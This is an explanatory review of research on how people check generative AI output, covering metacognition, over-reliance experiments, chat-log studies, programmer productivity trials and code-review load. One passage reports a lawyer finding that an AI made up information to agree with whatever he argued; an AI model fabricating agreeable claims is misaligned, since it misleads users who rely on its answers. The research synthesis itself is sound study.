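# Checking the output of generative AI: over-reliance, the cost of verification, and how explanations and provenance displays affect trust

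## Why checking takes more self-monitoring than doing the work oneself

Metacognition is monitoring and controlling one's own thinking, as when a student notices that she hasn't understood a page and rereads it. The developmental psychologist John Flavell popularised the concept in the late 1970s, and later researchers linked it to academic performance, problem-solving and decision-making. In *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI*, Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues (2024) argue that working with generative AI, which produces text, images or program code on request, demands a lot of monitoring and control, much as managing a team does. A manager has to know what she wants, decide what to delegate, split it into tasks that others can do and judge the results.

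Users have to monitor their own thinking from the moment they type a prompt. Someone writing an email to a senior colleague adopts a suitable tone without putting it into words, but to get the same email from ChatGPT, she often has to spell the tone out, which means being aware of goals that would otherwise stay implicit. If the result disappoints her, she has to work out why, because each explanation calls for a different next step. Her prompt may have been vague, a setting may have been wrong, the system may be poor at this kind of task, or it may have happened to give a bad answer, since its answers to the same request vary.

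To decide what to delegate, people have to compare how well they would do the job alone with how well they would do it with the AI. They base that comparison partly on feeling. In studies of external reminders that Tankelevitch and colleagues review, people with less confidence in themselves relied more on the reminders, even after the researchers controlled for their actual performance.

Confidence matters again when the output arrives. A person reading a generated summary has to decide whether she is sure enough to use it, and her confidence helps only if it tracks her actual success at judging such summaries. It can do this in two ways. Calibration is the match between average confidence and average success. Discrimination, which psychologists also call resolution, is the ability to tell right cases from wrong ones. If eight summaries out of ten are right and a reader says she is 80% sure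 of each one, she is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which two are wrong.

Tankelevitch and colleagues distinguish metacognitive demand from cognitive load, the total mental effort that a task takes. Typing a prompt instead of speaking it adds load but requires hardly any extra self-monitoring. A tool can therefore make a job easier overall while requiring people to monitor their own judgement more. This matters for the survey evidence below, in which most workers say that AI saves them effort.

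### Four features that make generated content hard to judge

Checking a generated report, slide deck or program takes much more work than glancing at an autocomplete suggestion, and people tend to lower their standards as the work mounts up. In experiments by the psychologist Rakefet Ackerman, the longer people spent on a reasoning problem, the less certain they needed to be before they answered, even when they could reply "I don't know". Ackerman studied people solving problems, so applying her findings to checking is an extrapolation, and Tankelevitch and colleagues call the effect on AI users unclear. If it does carry over, a reader will accept the last page of a long draft on weaker grounds than the first. Tankelevitch and colleagues also cite reports that people who program but aren't professional programmers only "eyeball" what the AI gives them.

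Generated text appears quickly and is easy to read. Psychologists call the subjective ease of a mental task processing fluency, and people treat that ease as a sign that they are right. In one experiment, participants judged answers as more correct when they appeared on screen sooner after the problem. In another, people who retrieved a memory easily were more confident that they would remember it later, although easy retrieval went with worse memory afterwards. Faster online search results also raised people's confidence that they would remember what they had found. Tankelevitch and colleagues suggest that the speed and polish of AI output could similarly raise users' confidence both in the output and in their own ability to evaluate it. People who feel sure think for less time and change their minds less often, so users made overconfident by fluent output would also spend less time checking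 it and be less likely to catch its errors.

Generative AI often makes different errors from people, and these can include subtle mistakes that no human colleague would make. An experienced editor knows where junior staff go wrong and looks there, but expertise in a subject does not automatically include knowing how an AI system fails. People therefore need separate grounds for confidence in each. Programmers have had to learn new debugging habits for this reason. In one study, manufacturing designers could not tell whether a feature of a generated design was intentional or a glitch.

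Finally, many outputs have no objective measure of quality. People adjust their confidence by comparing it with results, such as the share of errors they caught, but there is no such measure for an email. Participants who wrote with a language model found its suggestions helpful even when they used none of them. They may have been right, but it is hard to see how they could have found out if they were wrong.

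Nearly all of this evidence comes from memory experiments, reasoning problems and web search, rather than from people checking AI output. Tankelevitch and colleagues noted in 2024 that research measuring and manipulating users' self-confidence with generative AI was missing. The closest work they had was on older systems that recommend a decision. In one such study, chess players' confidence in themselves predicted whether they took the AI's advice, but their confidence in the AI did not. The four mechanisms are plausible, and each has some laboratory support, but the idea that they apply to checking AI output began as theory.

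### Writing a briefing and checking one

The account implies that checking work differs from doing it. For example, an analyst might have to produce two pages on a new pension rule.

When she writes the briefing herself, she works out what it is for as she writes. She looks up the rule and remembers that one of her dates came from a news story, not from the regulator. She has trouble with the paragraph on exemptions and realizes that she does not yet understand them. By the end of the draft, she knows roughly where its weak points are without having made a special effort to track them. She goes back to settle the date and the exemptions, and stops when she has said what she meant.

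Now suppose that an AI system drafts the same two pages. The sentence with the doubtful date sounds as confident as those around it. The exemptions paragraph reads as smoothly as the rest, and because she didn't write it, she has no memory of finding the subject difficult. She therefore has no list of doubtful points to check. She can check every claim, which may take as long as writing the briefing, or check only some and hope she picks well. If she finds no errors, she can't tell whether the draft is sound or she has missed something. The text gives no sign of when she has checked enough, so she has to stop when she feels sure, and fluency and fatigue both affect that feeling.

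The memory experiments show that a sense of ease can also mislead people about their own minds, and writers overlook their own slips because they read what they intended. An editor checking a colleague's draft is in much the same position as the analyst checking the AI's, except that the editor knows the colleague's habits and can ask which parts he was unsure about. Checking seems always to have required more self-monitoring than a good writer needs, and long, fluent text with odd errors seems to increase the difference.

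As AI systems become more accurate, their errors become harder to catch, because people are bad at finding rare things. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for a tool among pictures of other objects. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. They gave up each search sooner when they seldom found anything.

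At those rates, the total number of misses still fell, from about 35 per thousand displays when tools were common to about 3 when they were rare. A more accurate system can therefore leave fewer errors in the finished work even though the person checking is more likely to miss each error it makes. The volunteers knew what a tool looks like, whereas a reader of generated text seldom knows what form an error will take. The experiment did not test whether the effect is as large in reading as in looking at pictures.

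### An experiment with missing steps

In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch tested part of this account, which two of them had helped write. They asked 200 adults in the United States to plan four events: a staff retreat, an office recruitment day, a camping weekend and a dinner party. Participants could press a button to see advice from an AI system. For each event, everyone who pressed it saw the same text, written by GPT-4, from which the researchers had deleted one important step. The dinner party advice, for instance, left out sending the invitations. The instructions warned that AI systems make mistakes, and the most complete plan for each event earned a $10 bonus. Before and after making each plan, participants rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI on a scale from 1 to 7.

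Participants asked for advice on 81% of the events. People who were more confident in the AI asked more often, and those who were more confident in their own planning asked less often. Both kinds of confidence therefore mattered in this task, unlike in chess. Many people then changed the advice little. Of the plans written after asking for advice, 53% scored above 0.8 on a 0-to-1 measure of textual similarity to it. The missing step appeared in 15% of the plans written with advice and 30% of those written without it.

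People who decline advice may be better planners, so Colombatto and colleagues repeated the experiment with 300 new participants and randomly assigned who would see advice. They showed it to 146 people on the two middle events, while the other 154 worked alone throughout. This time they had deleted three steps from each piece of advice. People with the advice included 18% of the deleted steps, and people without it included 25%. Because assignment was random, the advice probably caused this gap. The gap was about half the size of the one among people who chose whether to see advice. That difference may reflect the kind of person who asks for advice, though the deleted steps also differed between the experiments.

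Colombatto and colleagues reasonably conclude that participants did not check the advice thoroughly, but their measure does not establish this. A person who plans alone and remembers the invitations has thought of them without checking anything. The gap could arise because people who read the advice checked it carelessly, or because a ready-made list stopped them from making their own. Omissions are also among the hardest errors to catch, because there is no false statement to notice.

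The people who worked alone also did poorly, leaving out three quarters of the same steps. Plans written with the advice covered 55.5% of the steps in an ideal answer, against 43.5% for plans written alone. (A GPT-4 model scored both measures.) The advice made plans fuller but also made people more likely to omit the steps it had left out, which is a problem for anyone who judges a draft by how thorough it looks.

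The findings on confidence are weaker than the paper's title suggests. People who saw the advice ended up more confident in the AI than people who did not, and random assignment makes that result fairly solid. Colombatto and colleagues also report that advice raised people's confidence in themselves, but the two groups showed no average difference in self-confidence after the task. The claim is based on ratings before the task predicting ratings after it less closely among people who saw the advice (a slope of 0.68 against 0.79, p = .042). This shows that their ratings shifted more, but not necessarily upward. Participants also rated their confidence in planning the event, whereas the theory concerns confidence in judging the output. Fluency may well inflate confidence in judging the output, but this experiment did not measure it.

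The two rounds gave different results on whether advice impairs people's knowledge of their own performance. Among people who chose to ask for advice, those with more self-confidence wrote slightly less complete plans. When advice was randomly assigned, more confident people wrote more complete plans, whether or not they had seen advice. Colombatto and colleagues cite other experiments in which AI help with logic problems did leave people overconfident.

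### What workers and scientists report

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) examined how people use AI in their jobs, rather than to plan an event for a small bonus. It shares three authors with the 2024 paper. The study surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week and collected 936 examples of tasks they had done with it. For each example, participants reported whether they had thought critically and how confident they were in themselves, in the AI and in their ability to evaluate its output. They also rated whether each of six kinds of thinking, from recalling facts to evaluating quality, took more or less effort than it would have for the same task without AI.

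Participants reported less effort in most examples for all six kinds of thinking, including evaluation, so the answers appear to go against the idea that checking is demanding. Evaluation took less effort in 55% of the examples they rated, about the same in 29% and more in 16%. But for each of the other five kinds, participants reported more effort in only 4 or 5% of examples.

Lee and colleagues list four possible explanations for a worker's report of less effort. The worker may have done the same thinking with better support, handed the thinking to the AI, or done less of it. Or she may have confused less effort on the task with less effort on the thinking, a confusion Lee and colleagues noticed in some written answers, often from people who were pleased with the AI's output. Only the first explanation would count against the theory, because a task can demand a great deal of self-monitoring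 even when the worker does very little.

The results on confidence fit that possibility. With the other factors held constant, each extra point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with about half the odds that a worker reported any critical thinking. Each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the task was associated with about 30% higher odds, and confidence in their ability to evaluate the output had a similar association. Workers with more confidence in themselves also reported putting more effort into evaluation. Perhaps people who know a task well notice more in an output that needs checking. Lee and colleagues note that their analysis does not establish causation.

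In their written answers, 56 of the 319 participants described extra effort in verification, which means checking an answer against something other than itself. One was a lawyer who found that the AI made up information to agree with whatever point he was arguing. Another 58 described obstacles to inspecting an answer, such as not knowing the subject well enough. Lack of time came up in 44 responses, including that of a sales representative who used AI to meet a daily quota and had little time to think about the result. These last two groups are hard to identify from a question about effort, because people who cannot check, or have no time to, will truthfully report that checking took little effort.

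These findings all rest on self-report, which limits what they can establish. Participants compared their work with AI to a remembered or imagined version without it. The researchers had first shown them examples of critical thinking to help them recognise it, which may also have led them to report more of it. The survey was also in English, 72% of participants were under 35, and all were regular users of AI.

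A direct test of the theory would give the same task to people with and without AI and measure how much monitoring each group had to do, for instance by having them think aloud. Neither of these studies did that. Colombatto and colleagues included a group that worked without AI, but they measured confidence and the content of the plans. Lee and colleagues asked participants to compare their effort with and without AI from memory. Tankelevitch and colleagues had earlier proposed several ways to measure monitoring in future work. The two later studies found that people given AI advice overlook more of what the advice leaves out, and that people who trust the AI report thinking less about its output. On this evidence, the claim that checking takes more self-monitoring than doing the work is still a well-argued inference.

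Science offers an example of what happens to a field when content becomes easier to produce. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain (Gamble, 2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, an interview with Codreanu). They reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research over the past two years, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown (Hall, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*).

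Those later stages include physical experiments and data collection, which are limited more by a shortage of laboratories and time than by a lack of self-knowledge. Codreanu gave Hall more relevant figures. Of the scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking outputs, and 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours a week, a quarter is an hour and 45 minutes. These are again people's own estimates, and heavy users of AI may be overrepresented because the scientists came from online panels.

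Codreanu also told Hall that the burden of checking differs greatly between fields. A mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, but a biologist with a predicted protein function has to build the protein and test it in a living system. How sure a scientist feels hardly matters if she can rely on a formal check. But if the only real test takes months, she has to judge which predictions are worth testing, and she has little besides her own confidence to go on until the result comes in.

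Usage logs give a partial check on these estimates. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking the AI to clarify, check or revise its output. This figure is not the share of outputs that were checked, because the logs don't show when a scientist looked up a source or reran a calculation elsewhere, and some follow-ups will have been about style. Within the same kind of task, the scientists followed up more often when a request called for greater scientific expertise. They may have sensed that they or the system were less reliable on such requests, or the answers may simply have been worse.

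## Real conversations: how often users question an answer

The OpenAI study of scientists counted follow-up requests to check an answer together with requests to restyle it. Biswas and Lin (2026) separated the two in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, using 489,283 pairs of an AI answer and the user's next message from two public collections. ShareChat contains conversations that people chose to share from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations recorded with users' consent. The newest conversations date from October 2025, so none involves a current model.

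Suppose a chatbot tells a user that, according to an agency's official notice, applications close on Friday. Biswas and Lin label the user's reply as checking if she asks for evidence or confirmation ("Where does it say that?"), challenging if she disputes the answer or offers a different one ("The notice says Monday"), and accepting if she simply moves on, perhaps by asking which documents to send. A reply that both asks for a source and offers a correction counts as challenging. Biswas and Lin excluded about a quarter of the pairs because the user's reply did not engage with any checkable claim or recommendation, which left 368,644 pairs.

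A language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, assigned the labels. One person then reviewed 200 replies from each of the three categories without seeing the model's labels, and agreed with 81% of the accepting labels, 89% of the checking labels and 92% of the challenging ones. Nobody repeated the review, so it is unclear whether a second person would assign the same labels. The review also did not measure how many checks and challenges the model had missed. The 81% figure matters most because most replies are labeled as accepting. If the reviewed sample is typical, about 50,000 replies with that label belong in another category, and some of those will be questions or objections.

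### What the answers offered, and which ones users questioned

Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of the qualifying replies (30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat). The true figure may be somewhat higher, given the mislabelled acceptances, or lower if people are more inclined to share conversations in which they argued with the chatbot. The count also leaves out answers that got no reply, including the last one in a conversation, which may be the one the person used.

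Of the answers that drew these replies, 31.9% invoked an outside authority, such as research, experts or a report, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. Biswas and Lin found the appeals to authority by searching for set phrases, and only two thirds of about 20 matches reviewed were judged correct. Adjusting for that lowers the share to about 21%, still 16 times the share with an address. Answers that invoked an authority were hardly more likely than others to include an address (the correlation was 0.03).

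Users may have seen more links than these figures suggest, because saved conversations can omit material that was on the screen. Perplexity is a search tool designed to show its sources, yet only 0.5% of its saved answers contain a web address. Even a saved link may lead to a page that does not support the claim.

Biswas and Lin then looked at which features of an answer were associated with users questioning it. For each feature, they estimated how much its presence multiplied the ratio of checking replies to accepting ones, and of challenging replies to accepting ones. A value of 1.10 for checking means 10% more checks per acceptance. They adjusted for topic, answer length, position in the conversation and model. Web addresses were too rare to adjust for the exact model, so for those they adjusted for the platform instead.

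| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Declines the request | 1.83 | 2.09 |
| Contains a web address | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Adds a disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Suggests that the user verify it | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Invokes an outside authority | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Expresses uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Expresses strong confidence | 0.96 | 1.08 |

Most features were associated with both kinds of questioning. The 0.96 for confidence is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Only uncertainty was clearly more associated with one kind than the other, and it favoured checking by just 6%.

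Differences were larger within particular tasks. In technical help, expressions of uncertainty were associated with slightly more checking (1.08) and fewer challenges (0.86). Among people looking for information, refusals were associated with more checking (1.83) and many more challenges (2.93). Visible reasoning text was associated with more challenges in ShareChat but more checking in WildChat, so it is hard to generalise about its relationship to either behaviour.

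The wording of an answer did not necessarily cause the user's reply. Hard questions may produce both more hedging and more mistakes for users to object to, and links may be common in answers to people who have already asked for sources. The features of an answer also predicted the type of reply poorly, scoring 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The topic, the purpose of the conversation and the position within it scored 0.59.

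Users questioned answers much more often in some conversations than in others. In the top tenth of the 18,847 conversations with at least five qualifying replies, users questioned about 71% of the answers or more. This top group included 14.0% of the technical conversations, 12.4% of those in which users sought information, and 5.2% of those about writing.

Challenges also tended to follow one another. After a challenge, 34.6% of the next replies were also challenges, compared with 10.1% after an acceptance. Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of the replies within each conversation to test whether one challenge provokes the next or some conversations just contain many challenges. About three quarters of the gap remained (18.3 points out of 24.6), so most of it reflects differences between conversations. Those differences could lie in the person, the task or the quality of the answers. For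 example, a user who reports five times that a program still crashes is asserting an error each time, whatever her general attitude to AI.

### What a conversation log leaves out

Neither collection records clicks on links or searches elsewhere. A user who checks the chatbot's answer against the agency's notice counts as accepting it if she finds it right and moves on, but as challenging it if she finds it wrong and says so. If she has doubts and closes the window, she leaves no reply to label. "Are you sure?" counts as checking, although it only returns the question to the system that gave the answer. The labels also don't distinguish mistaken challenges from correct ones.

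Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* is hard to interpret for the same reason. When Claude produced an artifact, such as a document or a program, users were less likely than in other conversations to check facts (by 3.7 percentage points), question Claude's reasoning (3.1 points) or point out missing context (5.2 points). Polished output may make people less careful, as the research on fluency would suggest, but users could also run a program or correct a document outside the chat, where Anthropic would not see it.

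Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, also recorded what people did outside the chat. They gave 199 adults six multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer and a button that opened a Google search. The chatbot was right on three questions, chosen at random, and wrong on the other three. Participants could use any other website or AI tool, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. One question asked which non-primate animals first showed that they recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, but many websites name Asian elephants, which was also the chatbot's wrong answer.

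Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for every question and 63 for none. Participants were no more likely to open them when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They searched more often when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, but that impression was a poor guide, since it also led them to reject correct answers. Very few followed the chatbot's links, which accounted for about 1% of the ordinary pages participants opened.

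Visiting a larger number of ordinary websites did not make participants more accurate. This was a harsh test of web search, because Yazan and colleagues had chosen questions on which sources conflict and had taken the wrong options from misleading search results. Participants who consulted more AI tools got more answers right, and Yazan and colleagues suggest consulting several tools as a way to verify answers. However, participants did no better on questions for which they opened more AI pages than usual. The higher accuracy may therefore reflect the kind of person who consults several AI tools rather than an effect of consulting them.

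### Routine or distrust

The split between people who always search and people who never do looks like a difference in habits. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) argues that frequent users often check out of routine. Research on automation has tended to assume instead that people check less as they trust more. Pyae compares checking a chatbot to proofreading, which skilled professionals do as a normal part of their work. On this view, designers should make checking easier, for example by putting sources beside claims, rather than expect trust to replace it.

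In a survey of 153 people, most of them students and nearly all of them regular chatbot users, 67.3% agreed that they double-check information from a chatbot before acting on it, while 36.6% agreed that they generally trust its answers. The two ratings were uncorrelated (r = .01). One participant wrote that they usually trust the chatbot if it has all the necessary data, but added, "i always check the response."

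The lack of correlation depends partly on five people who gave the same rating to all ten items. Uniform answers like these can hide a negative relationship, because a person who ticks "agree" throughout appears both trusting and careful. Without those five, the correlation was −.12, with a 95% confidence interval from −.28 to .04. This interval is compatible with no relationship or with a modest tendency for trusting people to check less. Pyae measured trust and checking with one question each, which would make such a tendency harder to detect. Pyae therefore claims only to have found no moderate or strong relationship.

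The experiment by Yazan and colleagues supports half of the argument. Most participants treated all six questions alike, and whether an answer was right had no detectable effect on whether they looked it up. This behavior fits a routine, although for 63 of them the routine was not to look anything up. But people who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open ordinary websites, and trust predicted this better than anything else the researchers measured. The survey of workers by Lee and colleagues had a similar result.

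Even this does not show that trust discourages checking. Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the six questions, when participants who had looked things up had often just found that the chatbot was wrong. Checking may therefore have lowered their trust, rather than low trust leading them to check.

Routine checking can also come from distrust, since a person who decided long ago that chatbots are unreliable may now check everything without thinking about it. There is fairly good evidence that people have settled habits of checking, but the evidence that those habits are unrelated to distrust is weak.

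### Copying, rereading and scrolling

Page-visit records reveal little about what people do with an answer. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the mouse and keyboard activity of 77 people using a chatbot based on GPT-4. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to make plausible errors and defend them. Participants had 15 minutes for each of three tasks: ranking 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarising a 700-word article about sneezing and planning a trip to Copenhagen.

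Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong. For the summary and the trip, Liu and colleagues measured it by how many of the planted errors (11 in the summary and 20 in the travel advice) remained in the finished work. For the ranking, they compared each person's score using the chatbot with their score on a similar exercise without it. On average, people ranked the items worse with the chatbot.

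The researchers cut the recordings into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar ones. This produced 154 groups, of which 54 held up on data they had set aside. Over-reliance was unusually high or low in 18 of those 54.

In the trip task, where copying differed most clearly, people who kept many errors typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often taking whole paragraphs unedited. Those who kept few errors copied and pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes revised the text afterward. In the ranking task, one group of seven over-reliant people went back to the chatbot's answer for each item, switching windows three or four times in ten seconds. People who relied on it less read the answer and then worked through the ranking themselves.

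Some people scrolled through the instructions or the article, pausing as they went, before turning to the chatbot. This pattern never appeared in the groups with high over-reliance. When summarising the article, over-reliant people scrolled quickly to prominent parts of the page and pasted long blocks of text, while more careful users placed the cursor precisely and made small edits.

Copying and error are linked partly by definition, because anyone who pastes a faulty paragraph unchanged keeps its errors. Whether people read the task first is more informative, since reading it does not guarantee a better result. But motivated people may both read carefully and catch more errors, without the careful reading being the cause. The groups were also small, and the time limit may have pushed people to copy.

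Nine people in the ranking task paused, then typed and reworded questions to the chatbot, such as "But there is no air on the moon?", but these stretches of the task fell in a group with high over-reliance. One participant reported discussing a disagreement with the chatbot until "it convinced me". In Biswas and Lin's collections, messages like these would count as checking or challenging, even when the user went on to accept the wrong answer.

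## Programmers: how long checking takes and who does it

A chat log can show that a user questioned an answer, but not how long she spent checking it or whether the AI still saved her time. The best measurements of both come from programming, because programmers' tools record when someone writes code, when a colleague reviews it and when anyone later undoes it.

For a single task, the time a person needs with AI is roughly:

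time with AI = prompting + checking + (chance of repair × repair time)

Suppose a programmer could fix a bug on her own in 60 minutes. With AI, she spends 5 minutes writing the prompt and 25 minutes checking the code. Three times in ten, she finds a problem that takes another 50 minutes to fix. On average the job takes her 5 + 25 + 0.3 × 50 = 45 minutes, a quarter less than without AI. If checking takes 35 minutes and half of the results need repair, the average is 5 + 35 + 0.5 × 50 = 65 minutes, which is 5 minutes longer than without AI.

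A more accurate AI system makes it less likely that a programmer will have to repair its code. It shortens the checking only if she decides she can safely check less, and she may be wrong.

The sum also includes only the faults that she finds. If she skips the checking, she finishes in 5 minutes and repairs nothing, and whoever reviews, runs or maintains the code has to deal with any faults in it. Measuring only her time therefore leaves out the effect on these other people.

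### A randomised trial in early 2025

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, timed 16 open-source developers for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as faults to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, among the best models of the time. The tasks took two hours on average, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

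Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate, with experts in economics predicting a 39% cut and experts in machine learning a 38% cut.

In the screen recordings, developers chose not to use AI on about one in six of the tasks where the coin flip allowed it. The 19% is therefore the effect of having AI available rather than of using it on every task. With only 16 developers, a few unusual ones could have shifted the result.

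The researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds, and 74 tasks had recordings good enough to analyse. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for the AI. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up AI code.

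Checking accounts for only part of the slowdown. A task that would take 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, and checking took 9% of that time, or about 11 minutes. Without the checking, the task would still have taken about 108 minutes. The 9% probably understates verification, because the researchers labeled testing and debugging separately, and running AI-written code to see whether it works is also verification. Rejected suggestions take additional time, because the developer has to ask for the code, wait for it and read it, and then write her own.

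Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about how much AI would help.
- They knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and they slowed down more on the tasks they knew best.
- The projects were large and complex, and developers reported that AI did worse in such surroundings.
- The AI's output was unreliable.
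- The AI lacked the unwritten knowledge that the developers had of their projects.

The evidence was unclear for ten other causes and pointed against the remaining six. Becker and colleagues call all these findings suggestive because they rest on interviews and comparisons within small groups of tasks.

Most of the five factors fit the comparison between time saved and time spent on repairs. A developer who knows the code well already works quickly without AI, so AI can save them less time. Unreliable output, a complicated project and missing background knowledge all make repairs more likely. Over-optimism could explain why people kept using AI on tasks where it slowed them down.

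Even after finishing the work, the developers misjudged AI's effect on their time by 39 percentage points. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken less effort for less time, much as some of the workers surveyed by Lee and colleagues confused an easier task with easier thinking.

### Developers who won't work without AI

The trial tested tools from the first half of 2025, which have improved a great deal since. METR began a second experiment that August with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The following February, METR (2026) estimated that AI changed the time needed by −18% for the returning developers and −4% for the new ones. The confidence intervals ran from −38% to +9% and from −15% to +9%, so both include zero.

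METR considers these data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take the developer 20 hours alone. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put more people off. Developers who switched between tasks while several AI agents worked at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

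The missing tasks and people are probably those for which AI saves the most time, so METR thinks its estimates understate the true gain. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where the developers had expected AI to save at least an hour. TFD then estimated a speed-up of about 20% by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the most favourable ones in the data. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favour a large speed-up and offers the figure only as an illustration.

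The first trial had a milder form of the same problem. A participant admits in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* to holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The 19% slowdown may therefore also be somewhat overstated.

METR has since tried methods that do not require anyone to give up AI. In a survey published in May 2026, it asked 349 technical workers about their own gains. The median worker reported working three times as fast, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. The gap may arise because people use AI for low-value tasks that it speeds up, such as building an unnecessary dashboard. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR also examined seven people who reported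 at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains (METR, 2026).

The latest estimate comes from METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026). In this pilot, METR randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody worked without AI, so this figure cannot be compared with the 19%. The task is also unusually easy to check, since anyone can run the program and time it.

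Programmers probably work faster with AI now, though nobody knows by how much. The estimate that they spend 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output is even more dated than the estimate of the slowdown. It comes from people who mostly used AI inside an editor, whereas someone supervising several agents may spend far more of her day checking.

### Reviewers at a company that doubled its output

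METR's first trial counted the time developers spent revising their code after a colleague had reviewed it, but not the time the colleague spent reviewing. In most software teams, a programmer submits each change as a pull request, which someone else reads before the change is merged into the shared code. If programmers write more, their colleagues have more to read. According to Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

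He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, tracked the reviewers as well. They obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from an unnamed software company, covering January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company did not limit their spending on AI tools.

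The average active developer's monthly pull requests roughly doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, even though a target like this encourages people to split their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the increase in individual developers' output. He and colleagues also compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, and estimated that AI raised output by a factor of about 1.5. The rest of the increase reached all developers at once in early 2026, and the data cannot show how much of it was due to AI. Even the 1.5 estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

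The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The average load per reviewer therefore roughly doubled, and the way the company reviewed code changed.

| Share of pull requests with | At first | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| human approval without a comment | 50% | 50% |
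| a review by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

Because the total had tripled, people still reviewed more pull requests than before. But the share that nobody reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so the number of unreviewed pull requests grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The records don't show whether a silent approval followed a careful reading or was just a quick click.

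Pull requests that the company attributed to AI took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. They received about 9% more comments but went through no more rounds of revision. The times are total elapsed time, including nights and time in a queue, so they do not measure how long anyone spent reading.

Pull requests that went through careful review never returned to their earlier speed. Before AI use took off, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written human comment took about 63 hours or more from the first work to merging. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Across all the company's work, average delays at the slow end still fell, because fewer changes went through careful review. Late in the period, the company began letting AI review and approve some changes automatically.

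He and colleagues describe their case as close to the best a company could hope for. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied a much broader group of 718 firms that use the same software to track their engineers' work. After firms adopted AI agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. Reviews also took longer, drew more comments and more often led to revisions. Finished work, measured by the tasks that teams completed and put into use, did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%.

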